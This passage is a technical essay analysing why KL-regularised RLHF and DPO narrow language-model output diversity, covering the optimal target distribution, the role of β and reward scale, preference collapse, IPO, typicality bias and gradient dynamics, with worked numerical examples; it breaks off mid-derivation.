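$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi\ \|\ \pi^*)$$

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves this identity for any reward with an upper bound. The paper is mostly about RLVR, but the identity is algebraic and also covers the RLHF objective. It holds for every policy, optimal or not. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of $J$ is −β times the gradient of this reverse KL.

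When β is small, the objective still has a definite target distribution, but narrower distributions score almost as well. At β = 0.1 the highest possible value of $J$ in the example is 0.951. A completely collapsed policy, which always gives the first answer, gets a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.1 × log 2, so it scores 0.931. That is only 0.02 below the optimum, while the untrained reference model scores 0.77. Dymetman describes an extreme case in which two policies both give only top-scoring answers. The difference in $J$ between them shrinks to zero as β does, even though one may stay much closer to the target than the other.

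### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the target as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. They assume that rewards are never positive, so that $\exp(r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be a probability. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the target is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, conditional on their being inoffensive. Training a policy to approximate that posterior is variational inference, the field from which the term "mode-seeking" comes.

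Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even if training sampled every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. On their account, the KL penalty turns the problem into one of inference, which explains why RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

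The derivation is right, but the conclusion about diversity doesn't follow from it, because a posterior can be as narrow as the evidence makes it. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example leaves the target unchanged and gives the three answers likelihoods of 1, 0.90 and 0.37 at β = 1. Dividing the reward by β raises each likelihood to the power 1/β, as if the same observation had been made independently 1/β times. At β = 0.01, the second answer's likelihood falls from 0.90 to about 0.00005. Counting one observation a hundred times makes a posterior far too narrow, and the RLHF objective specifies that calculation when β is this low. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

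Their distinction between modelling and inference is more useful here. Modelling is choosing the target, and inference is getting the policy to match it, so a fine-tuned model can go wrong at either step. Reward sharpness is a problem with the target, whereas mode-seeking and optimisation dynamics are problems with how the policy approximates it.

### Comparing two answers

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. It cancels, however, when we compare two answers. Taking the ratio of their target probabilities and then the logarithm gives the formula at the centre of GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis:

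$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of one response over another under the target equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues work through three cases.

When two responses have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is $\exp((r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta)$, so doubling the reward gap squares the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, and get $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used for their summarisers, the same gap gives a ratio of only $e^2$, or about 7. The larger figure depends on a particular pairing of reward scale and β, so we can't infer much about RLHF from it without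 knowing how large reward gaps typically are.

A small β can nearly eliminate a bad answer and still keep several good ones. In the three-answer example, β = 0.25 gives target probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 for the good answers and 0.01 for the bad one, because the reward gap between good and bad is ten times the gap between the two good answers. If the bad answer scored 0.8 instead of 0, reducing it to about 1% would require a β of 0.06, and the second good answer would fall to 10%. The objective can suppress bad answers and keep several good ones only when the reward separates good from bad much more widely than it separates the good answers from each other.

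When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β never makes the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the other.

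They count this as a form of mode collapse because they use a demanding standard, under which a target is multimodal only if every high-reward answer has high probability. A target that keeps a 15-to-1 ratio leaves an existing imbalance uncorrected. The question here is what diversity RLHF removes, and the optimum removes none among equally rewarded answers.

Ties also change what happens as β approaches zero. If the second answer in the example also has a reward of 1.0, the target approaches 0.625 and 0.375, which is the reference model restricted to the two best answers and rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman proves that this limit holds in general for rewards of 0 and 1. The second answer now keeps more than a third of the probability, whereas it vanished when its reward was 0.1 lower. At low β, a reward difference too small for a reader to notice can therefore determine whether an answer keeps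 a large share of the probability or almost none.

**Unequal rewards and reference probabilities.** The two terms can pull in opposite directions, and they balance when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta \left(\log \pi_{ref}(y_1) - \log \pi_{ref}(y_2)\right)$$

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward modes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The other has a reward of 1.0 but a log-probability of −5.95, so it is about 6.7 times rarer. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. When GX-Chen and colleagues optimised a policy at several values of β, the preferred mode switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

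The target is diverse near that point, but only over a fairly narrow range of β. The ratio between the modes stays below two to one only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. At β = 0.01, the better-rewarded mode is about ten billion times as likely as the other. A different pair of answers would balance at a different β, so a single β cannot balance every pair, let alone every prompt.

The same answer can also be worded in many ways. If all the wordings of an answer have the same reward, the log-ratio formula also holds for the answers' total probabilities. If the rewards differ, an answer's total probability depends on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its wordings. At low β, the few highest-reward wordings dominate that average, so the target loses diversity in wording as well as in answers.

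### Why the direction of the KL does not matter at the optimum

A KL divergence, in either direction, is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the policy can represent the target, minimizing either the reverse or the forward KL between them therefore gives the target itself. At β = 0.1, both give probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.00. The target already has the lower entropy, so "mode-seeking" cannot explain the fall from 1.03 to 0.47. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this numerically with fits of a flexible distribution, which recovered both peaks under either divergence.

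The two directions do differ in how they rank policies that fall short of the target. Again at β = 0.1, a collapsed policy that always gives the first answer is closer to the target in reverse KL, at 0.20 against 1.81 for the untrained reference model. In forward KL, the reference model is closer, at 0.31, while the collapsed policy is infinitely far away because it never gives an answer that has an 18% share of the target.

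Mode-seeking could therefore still matter if training stops before the optimum, or if the policy cannot represent the target, as Dymetman argues can happen with language models. Any loss it caused would add to whatever loss is already in the target.

This comparison holds the target fixed, whereas a forward-KL penalty in the objective would also change the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the textbook intuition in the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

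They also claim that the objective causes collapse "by construction", whichever algorithm optimises it. The log-ratio formula supports this for answers with different rewards when β is low, but among equally rewarded answers, the target is concentrated only if the reference model already was.

### Does full support prevent collapse?

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a theorem that if the reference model has "full support", meaning it gives every output a positive probability, then so does the optimum. The proof takes one line, since a positive number times an exponential is positive. The paper's corollary, headed "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", is that a policy at the regularised optimum cannot become deterministic or restrict itself to a few outputs.

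The theorem is correct, but a distribution can have full support and still put almost all its probability on one answer. At β = 0.01, the target in the example gives the second answer a probability of about 0.00003 and the third about $10^{-44}$. Both are positive, but a user would see the second answer about once in 37,000 samples and would never see the third. If researchers drew 16 outputs, as Kirk and colleagues did, all 16 would be the same answer more than 99.9% of the time, and any diversity metric would show a collapse. The paper itself acknowledges most of this when it remarks that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward outputs as the coefficient goes to zero.

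Full support also doesn't distinguish a diverse policy from a collapsed one. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero apart from rounding, so a policy has full support even when trained without a KL penalty.

A more informative guarantee comes from bounding $Z$, which can be no larger than $\exp(r_{max}/\beta)$, where $r_{max}$ is the highest reward. It follows that

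$$\pi^*(y) \geq \pi_{ref}(y) \exp\left(-\frac{r_{max} - r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The bound protects an answer if its reward is within a small multiple of β of the highest reward. For the second answer in the example, the bound is 0.11 at β = 0.1, but only about 0.00001 at β = 0.01, which is practically no protection.

The penalty is also a weak defence because collapsing onto an answer that is already common adds little KL, so a low KL from the reference model is not evidence that diversity has survived. Dymetman shows that restricting the reference model to its acceptable outputs gives a KL of $-\log A$, where $A$ is the share of its outputs that are acceptable. By the same formula, keeping only the first answer in the example, which has a reference probability of 0.5, gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.007, whereas every sample that switches from the second answer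 to the first gains 0.1 in reward.

The penalty is still useful because, among answers with equal reward, it favours the split that preserves the reference model's ratio, whereas reward alone favours no split over another. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the penalty needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

### Entropy need not rise with β

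A stronger penalty does not always make the target more diverse. It does in the three-answer example, but only because the reward ranks the answers in the same order as the reference model.

Suppose instead that there are two answers, with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and that the rarer one has a reward of 1 and the common one a reward of 0. The entropy of the reference model is 0.33. As β falls, probability moves from the common answer to the rare one, which at first evens them out:

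| β | Probability of the rarer answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.004 |

The entropy is highest at β = 1/log 9, where the two answers are equally likely. For any β above about 0.23, the target is more diverse than the reference model, even though the objective includes the supposedly mode-seeking penalty.

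Differentiating the target's entropy $H$ with respect to 1/β shows when this happens:

$$\frac{dH}{d(1/\beta)} = -\text{Cov}\left(r, \log \pi_{ref}\right) - \frac{1}{\beta} \text{Var}(r)$$

The covariance and variance are over answers drawn from the target. As β falls, the variance term always narrows the target, and it matters more at low β. The covariance term widens the target if answers with higher rewards tend to be less likely under the reference model. In that case, weakening the penalty raises entropy at first. If answers with higher rewards tend to be more likely under the reference model, entropy falls from the start.

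The same β can raise diversity on some prompts and lower it on others. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of the target's outputs would pass a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0. The required β is 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs pass, and 0.45 if half do. If 90% already pass, any finite β pushes the share above 90%. These figures are calculated for RLVR, not measured in RLHF, but they hold for any reward that takes only two values, one unit apart. If the gap is wider, the required β grows in proportion. A fixed β therefore has very different effects on easy and hard prompts, and an average over prompts can hide those on which diversity rose.

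With three answers, the target's entropy can fall, rise and fall again as β decreases. Suppose the reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49, for an entropy of 0.74, and their rewards are 0.9, 1.0 and 0. At β = 0.1, the first answer has 95% of the target's probability and the entropy is 0.20. At β = 0.026, the first two answers are about equally likely and the entropy is 0.69. At β = 0.01, the second answer has almost all the probability and the entropy is 0.02. Raising β from 0.026 to 0.1 therefore makes the target less diverse, and the target is less diverse than the reference model throughout. Kirk and colleagues also found that per-input diversity, already below the reference model's, fell further when they raised β. No evidence shows that their reward model produced this pattern of rewards, but their result alone does not rule out that the policy was following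 its target.

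## How reward differences sharpen the output distribution

The target distribution is proportional to the reference model's probabilities times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Its narrowness therefore depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β, so readers can't determine it from a paper that reports only β.

### Reward scale and β

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that dividing the RLHF objective by β does not change which policy maximises it:

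$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] - \text{KL}(\pi\ \|\ \pi_{ref})$$

In this form, β appears only as a divisor of the reward, so doubling every reward gives the same optimum as halving β.

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Reweighting the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives a target distribution whose average reward is $s/\beta$ standard deviations higher and whose KL from the reference model is $\frac{1}{2}(s/\beta)^2$. Two teams might both report β = 0.05 while their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The first team's target would have an average reward two standard deviations above the reference model's, at a KL of 2 nats. The second team's would be 20 standard deviations above, at 200 nats. The reference model would produce an answer that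 good less than once in $10^{88}$ samples, so the normal approximation fails long before that point, and the target concentrates on the highest-reward outputs.

Developers often normalise rewards before training, which can mean either of two operations with different effects. One is subtracting a mean, which does not change the target distribution. Xiao and colleagues note that the amount subtracted can be the same for all prompts or different for each, and that the shift makes training more stable without changing the preferences the rewards encode. *T1* (2025), which trains a reasoning model and does not measure RLHF, uses "reward normalization" in this sense, shifting rewards to have a mean of zero.

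Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $s$, while leaving the penalty alone, changes the target because the effective penalty coefficient becomes β times $s$. When $s$ is computed separately for each prompt, the effect is largest where the answers hardly differ in quality. On a prompt with $s = 0.02$, the division multiplies every reward gap by fifty. If $s$ also comes from the policy's current samples, it tends to shrink as the outputs narrow, so the same reward gap has a growing effect and the policy no longer has a fixed target. Dividing both the reward and the penalty by $s$ leaves the target unchanged, because it only changes the size of the updates.

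### From a split vote to near-unanimity

If a share $p$ of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap that fits their votes under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log(p/(1-p))$. When the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the target's odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the share that the target gives to A, counting only these two answers.

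| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |

A 60/40 preference split stays 60/40 in the model's outputs only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and at β = 0.05 they exceed 3,000 to 1. Xiao and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 any preference above 70% turns into more than 99%, though the formula gives the same result for any preference above about 61%.

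This helps estimate how large reward gaps are in practice, which GX-Chen and colleagues' example left open. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects. Suppose two judges disagree 37% of the time and every pair of answers is equally contested. The vote on each pair then splits about 75 to 25, and the fitted reward gap is about 1.1. At the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, this gap makes the better answer about six billion times as likely as the other. So with an unrescaled Bradley-Terry reward, commonly used values of β imply a very sharp target even when judges often disagree.

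Whether that is a fault depends on why the judges disagree. If 60% of judges pick the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time improves on the judges. But if the question is whether to serve tea or coffee, a model that gives the majority's choice 98% of the time almost never offers what the other 40% wanted. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two cases the same because both produce the same comparisons. Xiao and colleagues therefore want a model to reproduce the judges' split only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

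### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a trained model practically ignores a minority preference. They argue that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A small β is enough to cause it, as the table shows, but they set β = 1 for most of their analysis and attribute the collapse to the reference model.

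At β = 1, the target multiplies the odds from the reward by the odds from the reference model. If 60% of judges prefer A but the reference model gives B odds of 99 to 1, the target gives A a share of only 1.5%. Lowering β to 0.05 raises A's share to 97%. The reference model's bias therefore matters much more near β = 1 than at low β, where the reward determines nearly everything. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the bias survives when another f-divergence (a family that includes both directions of KL) replaces the reverse KL, so in their account the direction of the KL is not the cause.

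To measure how unevenly reference models weight different responses, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response's share of the pair's combined probability was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that response length contributes, because a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length.

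That explanation weakens the link to minority opinions. If two 100-token responses have average log-probabilities per token of −1.0 and −1.1, the first is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. Yet both may express the same view, and any view can be worded in very many ways. An extreme ratio between two texts is therefore weak evidence of how often the model expresses each opinion.

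#### Deriving the matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues look for a regulariser $R$ that would make the optimal policy reproduce the reward model's preferences, which means that $\pi(y)$ must be proportional to $\exp(r(y))$. They maximise $\sum_i \pi_i (r_i + R(\pi_i))$ subject to the probabilities summing to 1, and get the condition

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0$$

If the policy matches the preferences, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $(\pi R)' = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$, and integrating gives

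$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms don't depend on the policy, so the objective reduces to expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The entropy has a weight of 1, and the reference model no longer appears.

This objective equals a constant minus the reverse KL from the policy to the distribution proportional to $\exp(r)$. So the proposed fix for collapse still minimises a reverse KL, but it removes the bias at the optimum by changing the target distribution. If minimising a reverse KL caused collapse regardless of the target, this fix could not work even in theory.

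In practice the pure version failed for another reason. Nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of just ten tokens. Without a reference model to make gibberish unlikely, there can be enough of it to outweigh the sensible answers, even if it scores badly. The trained OPT model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, against about 7 after standard RLHF. One Llama-2 output repeated the word "thank" over and over. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds a related weakness in Pythia models. Without a reference penalty, they quickly over-optimised the reward at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, whatever the weight on entropy, while runs with a KL penalty remained stable at the same rate.

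#### Results of the conditional version

Xiao and colleagues therefore switched to a conditional version, which applies the entropy term where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A 100-token response almost never has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the threshold to single tokens. The theorem behind the method concerns whole responses and does not directly cover a per-token threshold.

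They trained both models with PPO on a public dataset of 112,000 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. To score a model, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed the KL divergence between how the model split probability across the two responses and how the reward model did. A score of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model and β | Method | Mismatch | Entropy | Average length in tokens |
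|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

The mismatch fell by 29% for Llama-2 and 41% for OPT but stayed well above zero. Entropy also fell in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold, even though the method is based on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold pushes the model towards responses that already have high probability under the reference model.

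The figures do not show whether diversity fell. Entropies around 1 for responses of over 100 tokens must be per-token averages, and the matched models' responses were about twice as long as the standard models'. Multiplying entropy by length gives roughly 200 nats per response for the matched Llama-2 model and 113 for the standard one, but these totals do not measure whether the responses differ in content.

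Xiao and colleagues treat $r/\beta$ as the reward whose preferences the model should match, on the grounds that β can correct a reward model that has overfitted its data. But an overfitted reward model typically makes the gaps between rewards too large, and shrinking them takes a β above 1, while the experiments used values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.1, even a model that matched $r/\beta$ perfectly would turn a 60/40 vote into 98/2.

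### When the fitted reward gap is infinite

So far the fitted gaps have matched the judges' votes. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the vote is unanimous or the data are scarce. It shows that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the reward gap, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, although the second change is hardly noticeable.

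If every judge prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly only when the reward gap between them is infinite. The target then gives B a probability of zero however large β is, and the penalty has no effect on that pair. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes the converse, that scaling up the reward makes a judge who chooses randomly according to this model approach a deterministic one.

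The data can be unanimous even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of judges would choose A, and a developer asks three of them. The probability that all three choose A is $0.8^3$, or 51%. If only one judge compares each pair, the data are always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress this case because language models have so many possible responses that most pairs get few or no comparisons.

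#### Why DPO is more exposed

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, the separate reward model protects RLHF because it fits the data imperfectly and developers regularise it, which keeps reward differences finite. The reward model can still be overconfident, but the policy is trained on smaller differences than a perfect fit to the labels would require, so the KL penalty keeps some of its effect.

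DPO lacks this protection because the policy also serves as the reward model. For each labelled pair, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses grows, without ever reaching a minimum. The coefficient β affects how far the policy has moved by the time the loss is small. To fit a pair with 95% confidence, β times the change in log-odds must reach about 3, so at β = 0.1 the odds must change by a factor of about $e^{30}$. If training continues indefinitely, the odds grow without limit for any β.

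Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer, using ten random seeds and 18,000 steps per run. DPO ended with nearly all its probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. This collapse comes from labels that are consistent with an infinitely sharp target. It does not come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, because the policy could represent any distribution over the three answers.

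This mechanism could contribute to the drop in diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured at the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. But the evidence is limited, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained no language models. A real DPO run also stops long before the odds diverge, and its policy shares parameters across prompts, which makes it harder to fit each label perfectly.

#### Bounding the gap

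Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself. For each labelled pair, the loss pulls the change in log-odds towards a finite value, $1/(2\beta)$:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)} - \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_c)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and every rater prefers answer A, the IPO optimum at β = 1 gives A a probability of 62%, while DPO gives it 100%. Under IPO, then, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. If only 60% of raters prefer A and β = 0.1, IPO gives A 73%, compared with 98% under the Bradley-Terry reward.

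Part of this improvement is a change of scale. Near an even split, IPO's reward gap is about a quarter of the Bradley-Terry gap, so it behaves much like the standard objective with β four times as large. The two differ most near unanimity, where the Bradley-Terry gap grows without limit and IPO's levels off at 0.5. A finite gap still doesn't guarantee a diverse target, since at β = 0.1 a single label preferring A gives A 99.3% of the probability.

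Label smoothing, another common remedy, has the same limitation. If the loss assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the largest reward gap it can fit is log 9, or about 2.2. The penalty no longer fails completely, but at β = 0.1 the odds can still reach $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to 1.

### Typicality bias

If two answers have equal rewards, the target preserves their ratio under the reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that such ties are rare in practice because human judges break them in favour of whichever answer sounds more familiar. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and tend to find easily processed text more truthful. They use the log-probability of a text under a pretrained model to measure how typical it is, and write the reward as

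$$r(x,y) = r_{true}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{true}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the target gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{true}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

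Among equally useful answers, the target is the reference distribution raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and renormalised. This has the same effect as sampling the reference model at a lower temperature. Suppose the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the target probabilities are 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002, so a model that matches the target produces the first joke almost every time.

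This is a version of the reward-sharpness explanation that adds a claim about where the reward gaps come from. It also predicts that lowering β narrows the target distribution from the start, because answers that are already likely get higher rewards.

#### How Zhang and colleagues estimated α

The estimate uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts which response got the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the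 odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also measured how often five smaller base models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. Across four preference datasets, the models did so between about 52% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the test does not hold quality constant, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

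Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. The estimate therefore has to be divided by the response's length in tokens, $L$, which makes the exponent $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. At β = 0.1, a 20-token joke gets an exponent of 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the three jokes have probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. For a 100-token answer, the exponent is 1.06, which has about the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.95. The effect becomes large again only if β is much smaller, such as β = 0.001, where the joke's exponent is nearly 30.

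Interpreting α as a bias is also questionable. Two responses with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer writing may be more probable. Such a correlation would sharpen the target just as a bias would, but removing it would lower quality. The formula also assumes that typicality is measured with the same model used in the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured it with base models, whereas the penalty in RLHF usually uses an SFT model as its reference.

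*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* accepts the account and adds that more preference data would not remove the effect, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include the judges' preference for conventional responses. It cites the original estimate without making an independent one. Testing other datasets, and measuring typicality over whole responses under the SFT model, would give a better basis for the exponent.

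#### What the prompting results add

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for a single answer.

Much of the diversity gain from verbalized sampling came from asking for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the average diversity score for jokes was 30.0 when the prompt asked for one joke, 58.8 when it asked for a list, and 62.5 when it asked for a list with probabilities. For stories, the scores were 22.2, 29.6 and 34.7. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain prompt covered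 92.8% of the valid ones, while a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%.

These results show that tuned models can still produce many answers they rarely give by default. They are poor evidence about why the default output is narrow, because asking for a list would reveal the missing answers whether typicality, a small β or the training path had suppressed them.

### Rescaling the reward at a fixed β

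The direct test of reward sharpness would multiply every reward by a constant $c$, hold β and everything else fixed, and measure per-input diversity. A second run would divide β by $c$ instead. Both runs have the same target distribution, so any difference in diversity would have to come from optimisation dynamics, such as larger gradients. A third run could shrink the reward gaps among good answers while keeping the gap between good and bad ones. If sharp rewards cause the loss of diversity, diversity among good answers should recover without any change to β or the divergence.

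There does not seem to be a published RLHF experiment that does this and measures diversity, though it is hard to be sure that none exists. The closest experiments change β instead. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised β from 0.05 to 0.075, which at the optimum is equivalent to shrinking every reward by a third. Diversity rose and the alignment score fell, both in standard RLHF and in a variant with an added reward for novelty. This is the expected result if the target is sharp and the judges favour typical answers, but Kirk and colleagues found that diversity fell when they raised β.

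Xiao and colleagues' standard RLHF runs provide a wider test of the same kind. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the reward ten times as sharp. Entropy per token fell from 1.05 to 0.92 in Llama-2 but barely changed in OPT, at 1.84 and 1.85. Such small changes suggest that the policies were still far from their targets at the lower β. If so, the target's sharpness would determine the direction of training more than the diversity of the trained model.

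## What optimisation adds before the optimum is reached

At the optimum, two equally rewarded answers have the same probability ratio as under the reference model, but training can change that ratio substantially before reaching the optimum. A small calculation shows that this can happen even without sampling noise and with a policy that could match its target exactly.

### Two correct answers and a wrong one

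Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score, called a logit, for each of three answers, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Answers A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. The average reward is 0.4, and subtracting it from each answer's reward gives an advantage of 0.6 for A and B and −0.4 for C.

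The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a logit is the answer's probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) = \pi(i)\left(r(i) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. One unit step raises A's logit by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and lowers C's by 0.24. A gains more than B only because it was already more likely. Its odds over B go from 3 to $3e^{0.12}$, or about 3.4, although equal rewards leave the ratio at 3 in the target.

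The table follows the exact gradient further, in very small steps and without a KL penalty.

| Correct answers | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Target as β approaches 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.56 |

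Most of the concentration comes late. Between 90% and 99.9% correct, the average reward rises by only 0.1, but the ratio grows ninefold. B ends up rarer than it was at the start, even though it is a correct answer. Entropy is misleading early on because it rises while A is already becoming more likely relative to B.

This drift depends on the update rule as well as the objective. If each update raised a logit by the advantage, rather than by the advantage times the probability, A and B would both gain 0.6. The average reward would still rise, but the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 3. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, has this effect on a softmax policy.

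A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, so the example shows a tendency and can't predict the size of the effect. In general, as *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives, the log-probability of an output $y_i$ changes at the rate

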